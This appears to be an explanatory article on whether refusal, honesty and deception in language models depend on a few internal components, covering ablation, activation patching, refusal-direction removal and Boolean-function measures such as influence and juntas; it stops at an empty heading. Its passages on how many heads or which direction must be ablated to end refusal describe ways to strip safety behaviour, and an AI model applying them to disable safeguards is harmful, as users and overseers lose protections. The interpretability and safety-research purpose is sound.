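# Do safety behaviours in neural networks depend on only a few components?

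## What is a component, and what does switching one off show?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most models that people use have been trained to decline harmful requests and answer truthfully. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal computations produce behaviour like this. In ablation, one of its basic experiments, a researcher disables part of the network, runs it on the same prompts, and checks whether the behaviour still occurs. If refusal depended on a dozen parts out of a thousand, a developer could monitor those parts, and anyone with a copy of the network could delete them. Both would be harder if refusal depended on hundreds.

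### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. Much ablation work uses the picture of them from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and at any layer it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Layers affect one another only through this stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

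Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions. For a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then takes a weighted average of vectors that it computes from their residual streams. It adds a transformed version of that average to the residual stream at the given position. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case: heads that respond to "Monday" by raising the score of "Tuesday", and to "January" by raising that of "February". The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so removing one head removes one term from the sum.

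The feed-forward block processes each position separately and consists of neurons. The simplest neurons compute $\phi(w \cdot z)\,c$. Such a neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector $z$ with a fixed vector $w$, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, multiplies a second fixed vector $c$ by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream. Some models use a formula with two dot products, but each neuron still scales a single output vector by a single number.

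Many of these experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads. Each layer also has 14,336 neurons, for a total of 458,752. The neurons add their outputs to a residual stream only 4,096 numbers wide.

Because so many neurons share so few dimensions, there is no reason to expect each meaningful quantity to have its own neuron. The stream's 4,096 axes aren't special either, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and the matrices to match would give exactly the same model. So researchers also look at directions in activation space, measuring how far the residual stream extends along a chosen unit vector $\hat r$. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compute the direction that matters most for refusal as the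 difference between the stream's average over harmful prompts and its average over benign ones. To switch such a direction off, they remove the part of the stream vector that lies along it at every layer, replacing $x$ with $x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$. Many heads and neurons may have contributed to the part they remove.

Heads, neurons and directions are all components in the sense that matters here: a researcher can switch each of them off separately.

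### Ways of switching a component off

"Off" needs a definition. Later layers will take their input from the residual stream whatever happens, so the experimenter has to put something in place of the component's output, and Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, notes that a transformer has no null value to put there. Three substitutes are common:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
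- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output that the component had on a different prompt.

The choice of replacement value can change the result because a replacement can insert misleading information as well as delete what the component contributed about this particular prompt. Li and Janson (2024) call this effect spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Mean and resampled values keep whatever the component contributes on every prompt and stay closer to the network's usual range, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, while zeros can push the network well outside that range.

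Li and Janson measured how much this matters in GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, on a task where it has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For each head and each feed-forward block, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median component, that constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeros, 33.0 percent as much as the mean and 17.7 percent as much as resampled values. The constant contains no information about the prompt either, so they attribute all the extra damage from the three standard methods to spoofing. On this task, most of the damage those methods measured therefore came from the replacement values themselves.

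Oskin's results suggest that the choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. Oskin identified the components that carry a small model's prediction of the next token. Replacing them changed the prediction in 81 percent of cases with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values, so the choice made little difference. When Oskin instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. The figure for zeros overstates how well those components work alone, because zeroing the rest of the network also removes everything that was suppressing the predicted token.

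Activation patching copies an activation from another prompt, as resample ablation does, but the experimenter deliberately chooses that prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts that deal with the landmark, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with one component's output replaced by the saved value, and checks whether the score of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome". Both sentences are in English and about where a landmark stands, so the comparison does not pick out parts that deal only with those facts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead pick out the parts that represent the language.

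What patching tests depends on which run receives the copied activation. Suppose a model refuses one prompt and answers another. Copying an activation from the answering run into the refusing run tests whether the original activation was necessary for refusal. Copying from the refusing run into the answering run tests whether the activation is sufficient to cause refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Patching also works on directions. Gupta and colleagues studied models that refuse a request in chat but carry it out when they have software tools to call. They replaced the refusal-direction value in the tool run with its value from the chat run.

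Even a clean result needs a comparison, because removing any part of a network reduces its capacity somewhat, and a behaviour can then fail for reasons that have little to do with the part removed. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore also remove a random set of components with the same numbers of heads and feed-forward blocks, and attribute to the set under study only the damage beyond what the random removal causes.

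### How researchers score refusal, honesty and deception

The usual measure of refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Gupta and colleagues compute the same share for benign requests, where declining is a mistake. What counts as declining depends on the scorer. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics. It counts an answer as fulfilment if the answer contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology, and counts every other answer as a refusal. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a quicker method, searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". In a comparison with an independent judge on 160 answers, that search missed 34 of the 80 refusals, typically those worded differently.

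Honesty is harder to measure because a wrong answer may be a mistake rather than a lie, so true answers should be scored only on questions that the model can answer. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement about a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. A wrong belief counts against the model's accuracy but does not affect its honesty score. They record evasive answers separately from lies. Their automated scoring agreed with hand labels on 86.4 percent of 150 examples, so anyone using such a score should expect some answers to be mislabelled.

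Researchers measure deception by counting the false statements a model makes when it has an instruction or an incentive to make them. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, use both, with prompts like "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and role-play in which the model is a salesperson who must sell at any cost. Their experiments on attention heads use only questions that the model gets wrong less than 10 percent of the time when asked plainly and more than 90 percent of the time when told to lie. Ren and colleagues define deception more strictly and exclude prompts like "Say that the Moon is made of cheese", where nobody would be misled. By that standard, an answer to "Tell a lie" is a borderline case, since the reader asked for a falsehood.

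Ablation can also break the model, which makes its behaviour hard to score. A model that answers every request by repeating the same word has neither refused nor complied, but different scoring rules would give it very different results. Xie and colleagues' rule would count every answer as a refusal, because the output helps nobody, while a search for stock refusal phrases would count none. Ren and colleagues' honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so the broken model would be scored as perfectly honest. Huan and colleagues' basic lying score is one minus the probability of a correct answer, so the same model would get the maximum score for lying.

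So coherence needs a score too. Huan and colleagues score gibberish as 3 on a scale where the truth gets 0 and a convincing lie gets 9. That helps with single answers, but an average of 3 could mean that every answer was gibberish, or that a third were convincing lies and the rest were true. It seems safer to score coherence separately. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports coherence alongside refusal to show that a model which declined harmful requests had understood them. Gupta and colleagues screen for repetitive or non-linguistic text before they score anything, and they do not interpret the refusal rate when such text makes up 25 percent or more of the outputs.

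A separate label for broken output is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. *RefusalBench* (2026) has a category for non-responsive answers, and in one follow-up run a judge model put 58.1 percent of the answers there. On inspection, those answers were full of text, some of it long and technical.

### The mask and the ablation function

For a model with $n$ components, a mask is a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ in which $x_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The ablation function $f$ takes a mask and returns 1 if the model still shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. This is a Boolean function, meaning that every input and the output are either 0 or 1.

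Here is the ablation function of an invented model with three components, A, B and C, where the behaviour is refusal of a harmful request:

| A | B | C | Does the model still refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model refuses as long as A and at least one of B and C are intact. A researcher who switched off one component at a time would see the model stop refusing without A but still refuse when only B or only C was off, and might conclude that refusal depends on A alone. The fourth row shows otherwise, because the model also stops refusing when B and C are both off.

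For a real model, $f$ is definite only once the experimenter has fixed the replacement value, the prompts, and the rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities. Li and Subramani come close to this by writing the model's most probable next token as a function of the set of components that they set to zero, then averaging over test prompts to get an accuracy. Turning an average into a yes or no also requires a cut-off, such as refusal of at least half the harmful requests. A fall from 95 percent to 55 percent would not cross that cut-off, so it is worth keeping the underlying rate. Defining a separate function for coherence on the same masks makes it possible to distinguish a mask that ends refusal from one that ends sensible output altogether.

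Three components give eight masks. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B give $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits, and switching off one head at a time covers only 1,024 of them. A table of the outcome under every mask would be too large to write out, so researchers can only hope to learn its general shape. The mathematics of Boolean functions has exact terms for describing that shape, including influence, junta and noise stability. For each of the three behaviours, the question is whether the outcome depends on a few of the switches or on many. The answer may also depend on whether the switches are heads, neurons or directions.

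## What mathematical shapes could the dependence take?

Researchers can't test every mask, but they can test a few thousand random ones and average the results. The analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics, connects such averages to the function behind them. O'Donnell (2021), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, develops the subject largely through elections, with voters in place of switches. Terms such as "dictator" and "majority" come from this election setting.

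This section uses $-1$ instead of 0 because it makes the formulas simpler. $x_i = -1$ means that component $i$ is ablated, and $f(x) = -1$ means that the behaviour is gone. A random mask sets each switch by an independent fair coin toss, so all masks are equally likely and about half the components are off. A real model may well produce nonsense with that many components ablated, and masks that ablate only a few need a different weighting. But the theorems are simplest when all masks are equally likely, and the four shapes are easiest to compare in that case.

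### The Fourier expansion

Suppose that a behaviour survives as long as at least one of two heads is intact. A short polynomial gives the outcome for every mask:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1 x_2.$$

The four terms add up to 1 when both heads are intact or one is off, and to $-1$ when both are off.

Every ablation function has exactly one expansion of this kind. For $n$ components it is

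$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of components, including the empty set, whose product counts as 1. The number $\hat f(S)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $S$. To find it, multiply the outcome by the product of the switches in $S$ and average over all masks. For the pair in the example, outcome times $x_1x_2$ is 1 when both heads are intact and $-1$ on the other three masks, so the average is $-\tfrac12$.

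The constant term is the average outcome, which is $\tfrac34 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ because the behaviour survives on three of the four masks. The coefficient of a single head measures how much the outcome tends to agree with that head's switch. The coefficient of a pair measures how far the two heads' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Here it is negative because each head backs up the other. If the behaviour needed both heads, the expansion would be $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2$, with a positive coefficient on the pair.

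When the outcome is $+1$ or $-1$, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, by Parseval's theorem. In the example, each of the four squares is $\tfrac14$. We can therefore treat $\hat f(S)^2$ as the share of the function's weight on the set $S$, and ask whether the weight is mostly on single heads, on pairs, or on large sets. Because squaring removes the signs, the two-head backup and the function that needs both heads have the same squares, so no measure built from squares distinguishes them.

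### Three measures built from the squares

The influence of component $i$ is the probability, over random masks, that flipping its switch changes the outcome. O'Donnell shows that it equals the total weight on sets that contain $i$:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \sum_{S \ni i} \hat f(S)^2.$$

In the two-head example, this gives $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ for each head, as expected, because each head matters only when the other is off. In the earlier invented model, where refusal needs A and at least one of B and C, A has influence $\tfrac34$ and B and C have influence $\tfrac14$ each. Influence reveals the role of B and C that single ablations missed, because it averages over all the masks.

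Total influence is the sum over all components. A set with $|S|$ members contributes its weight once for each member, so

$$I(f) = \sum_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \sum_S |S|\, \hat f(S)^2.$$

It is also the average number of pivotal switches, meaning switches that would change the outcome if flipped, on a random mask.

For noise stability, take a random mask $x$ and make a second mask $y$ by keeping each switch with probability $\rho$ and setting it afresh with a coin toss otherwise. Half of the fresh tosses give the old value, so a correlation of $\rho = 0.98$ means that each switch flips with probability 1 percent. The noise stability is the average of $f(x)f(y)$, and its formula is

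$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \sum_S \rho^{|S|}\, \hat f(S)^2.$$

The outcome changes with probability $(1 - \mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f))/2$. For the two-head backup at $\rho = 0.98$, the stability is 0.9801, so the outcome changes about 1 percent of the time.

All three measures describe the same distribution of weight. Total influence is the average size of a set drawn according to its weight, and noise stability is the average of $\rho$ raised to that size. Weight on large sets therefore raises total influence and lowers stability. If each switch flips with a tiny probability $\delta$, the outcome changes with probability close to $\delta \cdot I(f)$, so total influence nearly determines stability under very light noise. With heavier noise, the probability of a change is lower than that product, sometimes far lower.

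### Four shapes for a thousand heads

A dictator is a function whose outcome is decided by one head, $f(x) = x_i$. That head has influence 1 and all the others have influence 0. A $k$-junta is a function that depends on at most $k$ of its inputs, in any way, so a dictator is a 1-junta and the two-head backup is a 2-junta. Stated exactly, "refusal depends on a dozen heads" means that the ablation function is a 12-junta, or agrees with one on nearly all masks.

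In a majority function, the behaviour survives when more than half of the heads are intact. An odd number of heads avoids ties, so this example uses 1,025, one more than Llama-3.1-8B has. A head then matters only if the other 1,024 split evenly, which happens with probability about 0.025. *Central Limit Theorem and Majority* (Bun, 2022) shows that the total influence for $n$ heads is close to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt n$, which is 25.5 for 1,025 heads.

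The figure 25.5 is the average number of pivotal heads per mask, and does not mean that about 25 heads matter. On 5 percent of masks the heads split 513 to 512 and all 513 on the winning side are pivotal, while on the rest none is. Knowing the state of a few heads also gives little information about the outcome. Someone who knew the state of 12 of the 1,025 heads could correctly predict the majority only about 53 percent of the time, and would need to know about 927 to predict it 90 percent of the time.

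A tribes function, an OR of small ANDs, divides the heads into groups, and the behaviour survives if at least one group is completely intact. The groups could be separate circuits, each able to produce a refusal alone, but only with all its heads. With 40 groups of seven heads and 93 groups of eight, 1,024 heads in all, the behaviour survives on 49 percent of random masks. A head matters only if the rest of its group is intact and every other group has at least one head off. This happens with probability 0.008 for heads in groups of seven and 0.004 for heads in groups of eight.

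With this function, keeping all seven heads in one group intact preserves the behaviour whatever happens to the rest, but an experimenter who wants to be certain of ending it has to ablate a head in each of the 133 groups. In the mirror-image function, the behaviour survives only if every group has at least one intact head, so ablating all seven heads in one group ends it. The two functions have Fourier coefficients of the same size, and hence the same influences and noise stability. These measures therefore don't distinguish between needing seven ablations and needing 133, a large difference for anyone trying to remove or protect a safety behaviour.

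Under parity, the most extreme shape, the behaviour survives exactly when the number of ablated heads is even. Every head is pivotal on every mask, so each has influence 1 and the total influence is 1,025. It is hard to imagine a language model refusing on this basis. Parity over a few heads, which is also a junta, is more plausible because two heads could cancel each other's effects.

Here is how the shapes compare when each switch flips with probability 1 percent (about ten flips in a thousand heads) and 10 percent. The majority figures use the large-$n$ limit that O'Donnell gives, $\mathrm{Stab}_\rho = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$.

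| Shape | Largest influence | Total influence | Outcome changes, 1% flips | Outcome changes, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Parity of 12 heads | 1 | 12 | 10.8% | 46.6% |
| Majority of 1,025 heads | 0.025 | 25.5 | 6.4% | 20.5% |
| Tribes on 1,024 heads | 0.008 | 5.2 | 4.9% | 31.6% |
| Parity of 1,025 heads | 1 | 1,025 | 50% | 50% |

A junta can also be noise-stable, and the number of parts a behaviour depends on does not by itself determine how robust it is. In the first row, a random disturbance of 1 percent of the switches usually misses the one that the dictator depends on. O'Donnell proves that dictators and their negations are the most noise-stable of all balanced functions, meaning those where the behaviour survives on exactly half of the masks. A balanced function has no weight on the empty set. Noise shrinks the weight on single heads by a factor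 of $\rho$ and the weight on larger sets by more, so a balanced function is most stable when all its weight is on single heads, which is true only of dictators and their negations.

Larger juntas can be more or less stable than the majority. The outcome of a 12-junta can change only if at least one of its 12 switches flips, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^{12}$, or 11.4 percent. The formula for noise stability gives a slightly lower maximum of 10.8 percent, which a parity of 12 heads reaches. A majority of just 11 heads has a total influence of 2.7, so its outcome changes at most 2.7 percent of the time. A measured figure of 6.4 percent would fit both a majority of all the heads and some 12-junta, so noise stability alone cannot distinguish between them.

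The size of the largest influences does separate the majority from the small juntas. If a balanced function depends on only 12 heads, their influences add up to at least 1, so at least one head has an influence of $\tfrac1{12}$ (about 0.083) or more. No head in the majority or the tribes function has an influence close to that. The distinction that matters is whether a function has any large influences.

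However, a function with large influences is not necessarily a junta. In a parity of all the heads, every head has the maximum possible influence. O'Donnell deals with this case by using stable influence, which multiplies the weight of each set $S$ containing $i$ by $\rho^{|S|-1}$ to discount a head's role in very large combinations. At most $1/((1-\rho)\varepsilon)$ heads can have a stable influence of $\varepsilon$ or more. For $\rho = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at most 50 heads, however big the model. In the parity of 1,025 heads, every head's stable influence is practically zero.

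### What total influence can establish

The simplest theorem is the Poincaré inequality, which says that the variance of $f$ is at most its total influence. If the behaviour survives on a fraction $p$ of masks, the variance is $4p(1-p)$, which equals the total weight on non-empty sets. Total influence multiplies each of those weights by the size of its set, which is at least 1, so it is at least as large as the variance. For a balanced function on 1,025 heads, total influence is therefore at least 1, and some head has influence of at least 1/1,025, or about 0.001. If only 1 percent of random masks preserve the behaviour, the variance falls to about 0.04 and the lower bound on the largest influence falls to about 0.00004.

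A total influence close to the minimum is strong evidence for a dictator. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) shows that a balanced function with total influence $I$ agrees with some dictator, or the negation of one, on all but a fraction $\tfrac32(I - 1)$ of masks. At a total of 1.1, one head would determine the outcome on at least 85 percent of masks. Unlike most of these results, the bound does not depend on the number of heads. However, it is uninformative beyond a total of about 1.33, because any balanced function agrees with a dictator or its negation on at least half of masks.

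The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem of 1988 improves on the Poincaré lower bound for the largest influence. In the form that *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) uses, every balanced Boolean function has an input with influence at least of the order of $\log n / n$, where Poincaré gives $1/n$. The proof assumes that all influences are small, so the masks on which any given head is pivotal form a small set. Small sets of masks have large boundaries, meaning that a little noise usually moves a mask out of the set. The weight on sets of heads that contain any given head therefore lies mostly on large sets, which makes the total influence high. Since the total is the sum of the influences of $n$ heads, at least one head has $1/n$ of it or more.

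The constant hidden in "of the order of" matters at a thousand heads. O'Donnell also proves a version with explicit numbers, in which the largest influence of a balanced function is at least $(9/I^2)\cdot 9^{-I}$, where $I$ is the total influence. At a total influence of 2 this is 0.028, about 14 times the average influence. Above a total of roughly 2.8, it falls below the average, which is then the better guarantee. Together, the two bounds guarantee that every balanced function on 1,025 heads has a head with influence of at least 0.0027. That is nearly three times the Poincaré figure, but finding a head with so little influence would hardly count as evidence of concentration. No theorem could raise the guarantee very far, because the largest influence in the tribes function is 0.008.

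The theorem has a more practical consequence for monotone functions, in which switching a head off never brings the behaviour back. Suppose an experimenter switches off the most influential head, recalculates the influences, switches off the next, and so on. As long as the outcome is still in doubt, the theorem guarantees a minimum drop in the survival rate at each step. It follows that a coalition of the order of $n/\log n$ inputs can force the outcome on nearly all settings of the rest, a result that *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) traces to Kahn, Kalai and Linial. For 1,025 heads, $n/\log n$ is about 148, which must again be multiplied by an unstated constant.

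The shapes differ in how many heads must be switched off to end the behaviour. For the majority function, switching off any 72 heads ends it on 99 percent of the masks for the remaining heads. For the tribes function, it takes about 130 heads, nearly one in each group. A behaviour can therefore have no individually influential heads and still be ended by switching off a modest fraction of the network.

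By Friedgut's junta theorem, from 1998, a function with total influence $I$ agrees on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of masks with a junta that depends on at most $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$ inputs. To build the junta, one keeps the inputs whose influence is above a small threshold, averages the function over all the others, and rounds the average to $+1$ or $-1$. Because the influences add up to $I$, only a limited number of inputs can exceed the threshold. However, the proof needs a threshold that is exponentially small in $I/\varepsilon$, so the limit on their number is exponentially large.

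Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, state the bound with an explicit base, as $9^{I/\varepsilon}$ inputs. For a total influence of 25 and an error of 10 percent, that is $9^{250}$, a number with 239 digits. The model has only about a thousand heads, and any function of them depends on at most that many inputs, so the theorem adds nothing. Even at an error of 50 percent, which a constant function achieves for any balanced $f$, the bound is a 48-digit number.

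This bound is smaller than 1,025 only if $I/\varepsilon$ is below about 3.2. A balanced function has a total influence of at least 1, so the error would have to be above 31 percent. Replacing the 9 with a 2 would relax the condition to $I/\varepsilon$ below 10, which is still impossible at a total influence of 25 because the error can't exceed 1. Eldan, Kindler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* that the tribes function makes the exponential form of the bound unavoidable. No theorem could guarantee closeness to a small junta from a total influence of 25, because the majority function has about that total and is not close to any small junta.

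Friedgut's theorem is also too weak to be useful for studying dependence on input tokens, which are a different kind of variable from components. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) calculated that, for texts of 256 tokens, the theorem allowed up to 1,024 tokens to each have at least a tenth of the total influence. They found between 5 and 10 such tokens in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. This comparison is weaker evidence against the theorem than it seems, since no more than ten tokens could each have a tenth of the total. But it does show that the theorem's bound can be too loose to rule anything out, even when a few inputs dominate. The paper recommends noise stability as a better measure of simplicity.

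Total influence is more useful for ruling out dependence on a few heads. Each head has influence of at most 1, so a function with total influence above 12 cannot be a 12-junta. If the total is low but no single head has a large influence, as in the tribes function, the behaviour is spread across many heads even though few are pivotal on the average mask.

### What noise stability can establish

Kindler and Safra's own theorem is that a function with very little weight on sets of more than $k$ components is close to a junta, whose size depends on $k$ and on the amount of weight on those larger sets, but not on $n$. Noise reduces the weight on large sets most, so a function that hardly ever changes under noise must have little weight on those sets. The theorem therefore has a second form, which is that any function with sufficiently low noise sensitivity is close to a junta.

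This is consistent with the majority, which is quite stable but not close to a small junta, because its weight on large sets is not sufficiently small. The majority's weight on sets larger than $k$ shrinks about as fast as $1/\sqrt k$. Kindler and Safra quote an earlier theorem of Bourgain's that guarantees a function is close to a junta if this weight is below a constant times $k^{-1/2-\eta}$, for some positive $\eta$. That requirement is just slightly stricter than what the majority can meet, so a function whose weight on large sets falls off distinctly faster than the majority's must be close to a junta.

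For a model with a thousand heads, these bounds are again too large to be useful. Bourgain's theorem allows the junta $k \cdot 10^k$ inputs, which is 200 for $k = 2$ and 3,000 for $k = 3$, so it could help only if nearly all the weight lay on single heads and pairs. Kindler and Safra's bound grows like $2^k$ for uniform masks, and in the noise version $k$ depends on the noise level. With 1 percent of switches flipping, $k$ is about 34, and $2^{34}$ is about 17 billion. Less noise makes $k$ larger. The theorem explains why high stability and small influences conflict, but nobody could use it to certify that a particular model's refusal depends on a dozen heads.

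Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved the Majority Is Stablest theorem in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (2010). Informally, a balanced function whose inputs all have small influence cannot be much more noise-stable than the majority function. The proof replaces the on/off inputs one at a time with normally distributed random numbers. If no input has much influence, each replacement barely changes the distribution of the result, so the problem can be solved with continuous variables instead. An older theorem of Borell's shows that the most stable way to divide the continuous space into two equal parts is with a flat plane, which corresponds to a majority.

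At correlation 0.98, the majority function's stability is $\tfrac2\pi \arcsin 0.98$, or about 0.872. If a balanced ablation function were clearly more stable than that, the theorem would imply that some input is influential. This looks like a useful test for experimenters, since it needs only random masks and no search for the important heads.

For any given margin above 0.872, the theorem guarantees that at least one head has an influence above some threshold, but that threshold may be too small for the head to be "influential" in the ordinary sense. The tribes function in the table is an example at the size of a real model. Its outcome changes 4.9 percent of the time under 1 percent flips, so its stability is 0.902, well above 0.872, yet no head has an influence above 0.008. The behaviour survives on 49 percent of masks, so a lack of balance doesn't explain this result. A stability of 0.9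 is therefore not enough to conclude that a few heads control the behaviour.

The theorem's error term gives the same warning. If every influence is at most $\tau$, the stability can exceed the majority's by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\log\log(1/\tau)}{\log(1/\tau)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.98$ and $\tau = 0.008$, this expression is about 16. Stability can never exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out unless the unstated constant in front is very small. The expression is large because the first factor becomes large when the noise is light, and the second shrinks extremely slowly as the influences get smaller.

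Heavier noise should therefore be a better test. With 10 percent of switches flipping, the tribes function changes 31.6 percent of the time and the majority 20.5 percent, which is the order the theorem leads us to expect. A dictator changes 10 percent of the time. If a balanced function changed only 12 percent of the time at that noise level, it would be hard to explain without influential heads, although the theorem's constants are too weak to prove they exist for a thousand inputs. Measuring each head's influence would show more directly whether such heads exist. The order of tribes and majority also reverses between the two noise levels, so measuring at several levels reveals more than measuring at one.

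*Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows a partial converse. Among functions with small influences, only those close to weighted majorities, in which heads count for different amounts, come close to the majority's stability. If experiments found no influential heads and a stability near the majority's, the natural explanation would be that many heads add small pushes in the same direction. The Fourier weights fit this explanation, since 64 percent of the weight in a majority lies on single heads, compared with about 3 percent in the tribes function, where almost everything depends on which heads are intact together.

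Most of these theorems assume a yes-or-no outcome, whereas a refusal rate can take any value between 0 and 1. Majority Is Stablest covers that case, since Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved it for functions with values in that whole range. O'Donnell notes that a balanced yes-or-no function of degree $k$, meaning that no term in its expansion involves more than $k$ heads, always has an input with influence of at least $1/k^3$. He adds that something similar would hold for bounded real values if a conjecture of Aaronson and Ambainis were true. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) confirmed the conjecture. So if a model's refusal rate varies substantially across masks and involves interactions among only a few heads at a time, at least one head must have a noticeable influence on it, however many heads the model has.

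## What can an ablation experiment say about the shape?

In most ablation studies, researchers start with the intact model and switch off one component at a time. They measure each component's effect with all the others left on, which is not the same as its influence, because influence averages over all masks.

The two can differ widely even in a model with only four components, A to D. The table compares four possible rules, giving influences for fair-coin masks, the smallest cut set and the smallest path set. A cut set is a set of components whose joint removal ends the behaviour. A path set is a set that, if left intact, preserves the behaviour whichever other components are removed.

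| The behaviour survives if | Single removals that end it | Influences | Smallest cut set | Smallest path set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is intact | A | A: 1, others: 0 | A | A |
| A or B is intact | none | A and B: 1/2 each, others: 0 | A and B | A, or B |
| all four are intact | any of the four | 1/8 each | any one | all four |
| at least two of the four are intact | none | 3/8 each | any three | any two |

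Under the "A or B" and "at least two" rules, removing any single component changes nothing, so an experimenter who removes only one component at a time cannot distinguish either rule from a behaviour that depends on none of the four. Under the "all four" rule, removing any one component ends the behaviour, but each component has an influence of only 1/8 because it makes a difference only when the other three are intact.

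The gap also shows up in real networks. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switched off a random 5 percent of the 22,720 filters in an image classifier and tried to predict how its output on each image would change. Predictions made by adding up the effects of single removals had a correlation of 0.34 with the real outcomes. The correlation rose to 0.65 when they used scores fitted to other random removals.

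In greedy ablation, the experimenter removes the component whose loss does the most damage, then repeats the comparison on the remaining components until the behaviour ends. This produces a cut set, but sometimes one far larger than necessary. In the mirror image of the tribes function, for example, removing any one group of seven heads ends the behaviour. No head looks more important than any other until some group has only one head left, and a greedy search that breaks ties at random will typically have removed about 360 heads by then. A graded score helps if removing part of a group already lowers it. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 1,024 heads make 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

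### Why a small cut set does not prove a junta

The "A alone" and "all four" rules both have a cut set of one component, although the first rule depends on a single component and the second on all four. In a large model, a behaviour can also have a small cut set and still depend on many components. Suppose a model's 1,024 heads form 512 pairs, and the behaviour survives as long as each pair has at least one intact head. Removing both heads of any pair ends the behaviour, so the smallest cut set has two heads, but the behaviour depends on all 1,024.

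Comparing the chosen heads with random ones does not solve this problem. In the mirror-image tribes function, ablating seven well-chosen heads ends the behaviour, while ablating 20 random heads has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so. A researcher could easily conclude that the behaviour depends on seven heads, when it depends on 1,024.

To support the claim that refusal depends on twelve particular heads, an experiment must also show that the model still refuses when only those twelve are running. If the behaviour is monotone, a single mask is enough to test this, because a model that refuses with all the other heads switched off will also refuse with only some of them off. However, that mask leaves only 12 of 1,024 heads running, so a failure to refuse may just mean that the model has stopped working. When Oskin kept only the components that carried a prediction, the prediction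 survived in at most a third of cases.

Patching disrupts a network less than ablation does, but it tests something different. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that all the other components keep running when an experimenter copies activations into selected heads, so if the behaviour returns, this does not show that those heads could produce it alone. Patching can also change a model's response even when other components would have preserved it after an ablation, so the paper uses both tests.

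A set of components that passes both the cut test and the path test may still omit one that affects the behaviour. Under the "at least two of four" rule, removing A, B and C ends the behaviour, and keeping A, B and C preserves it. But the behaviour still depends on D whenever exactly one of those three is intact. An experimenter therefore also needs masks that leave some candidates on and turn others off.

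### Random masks that leave most of the model running

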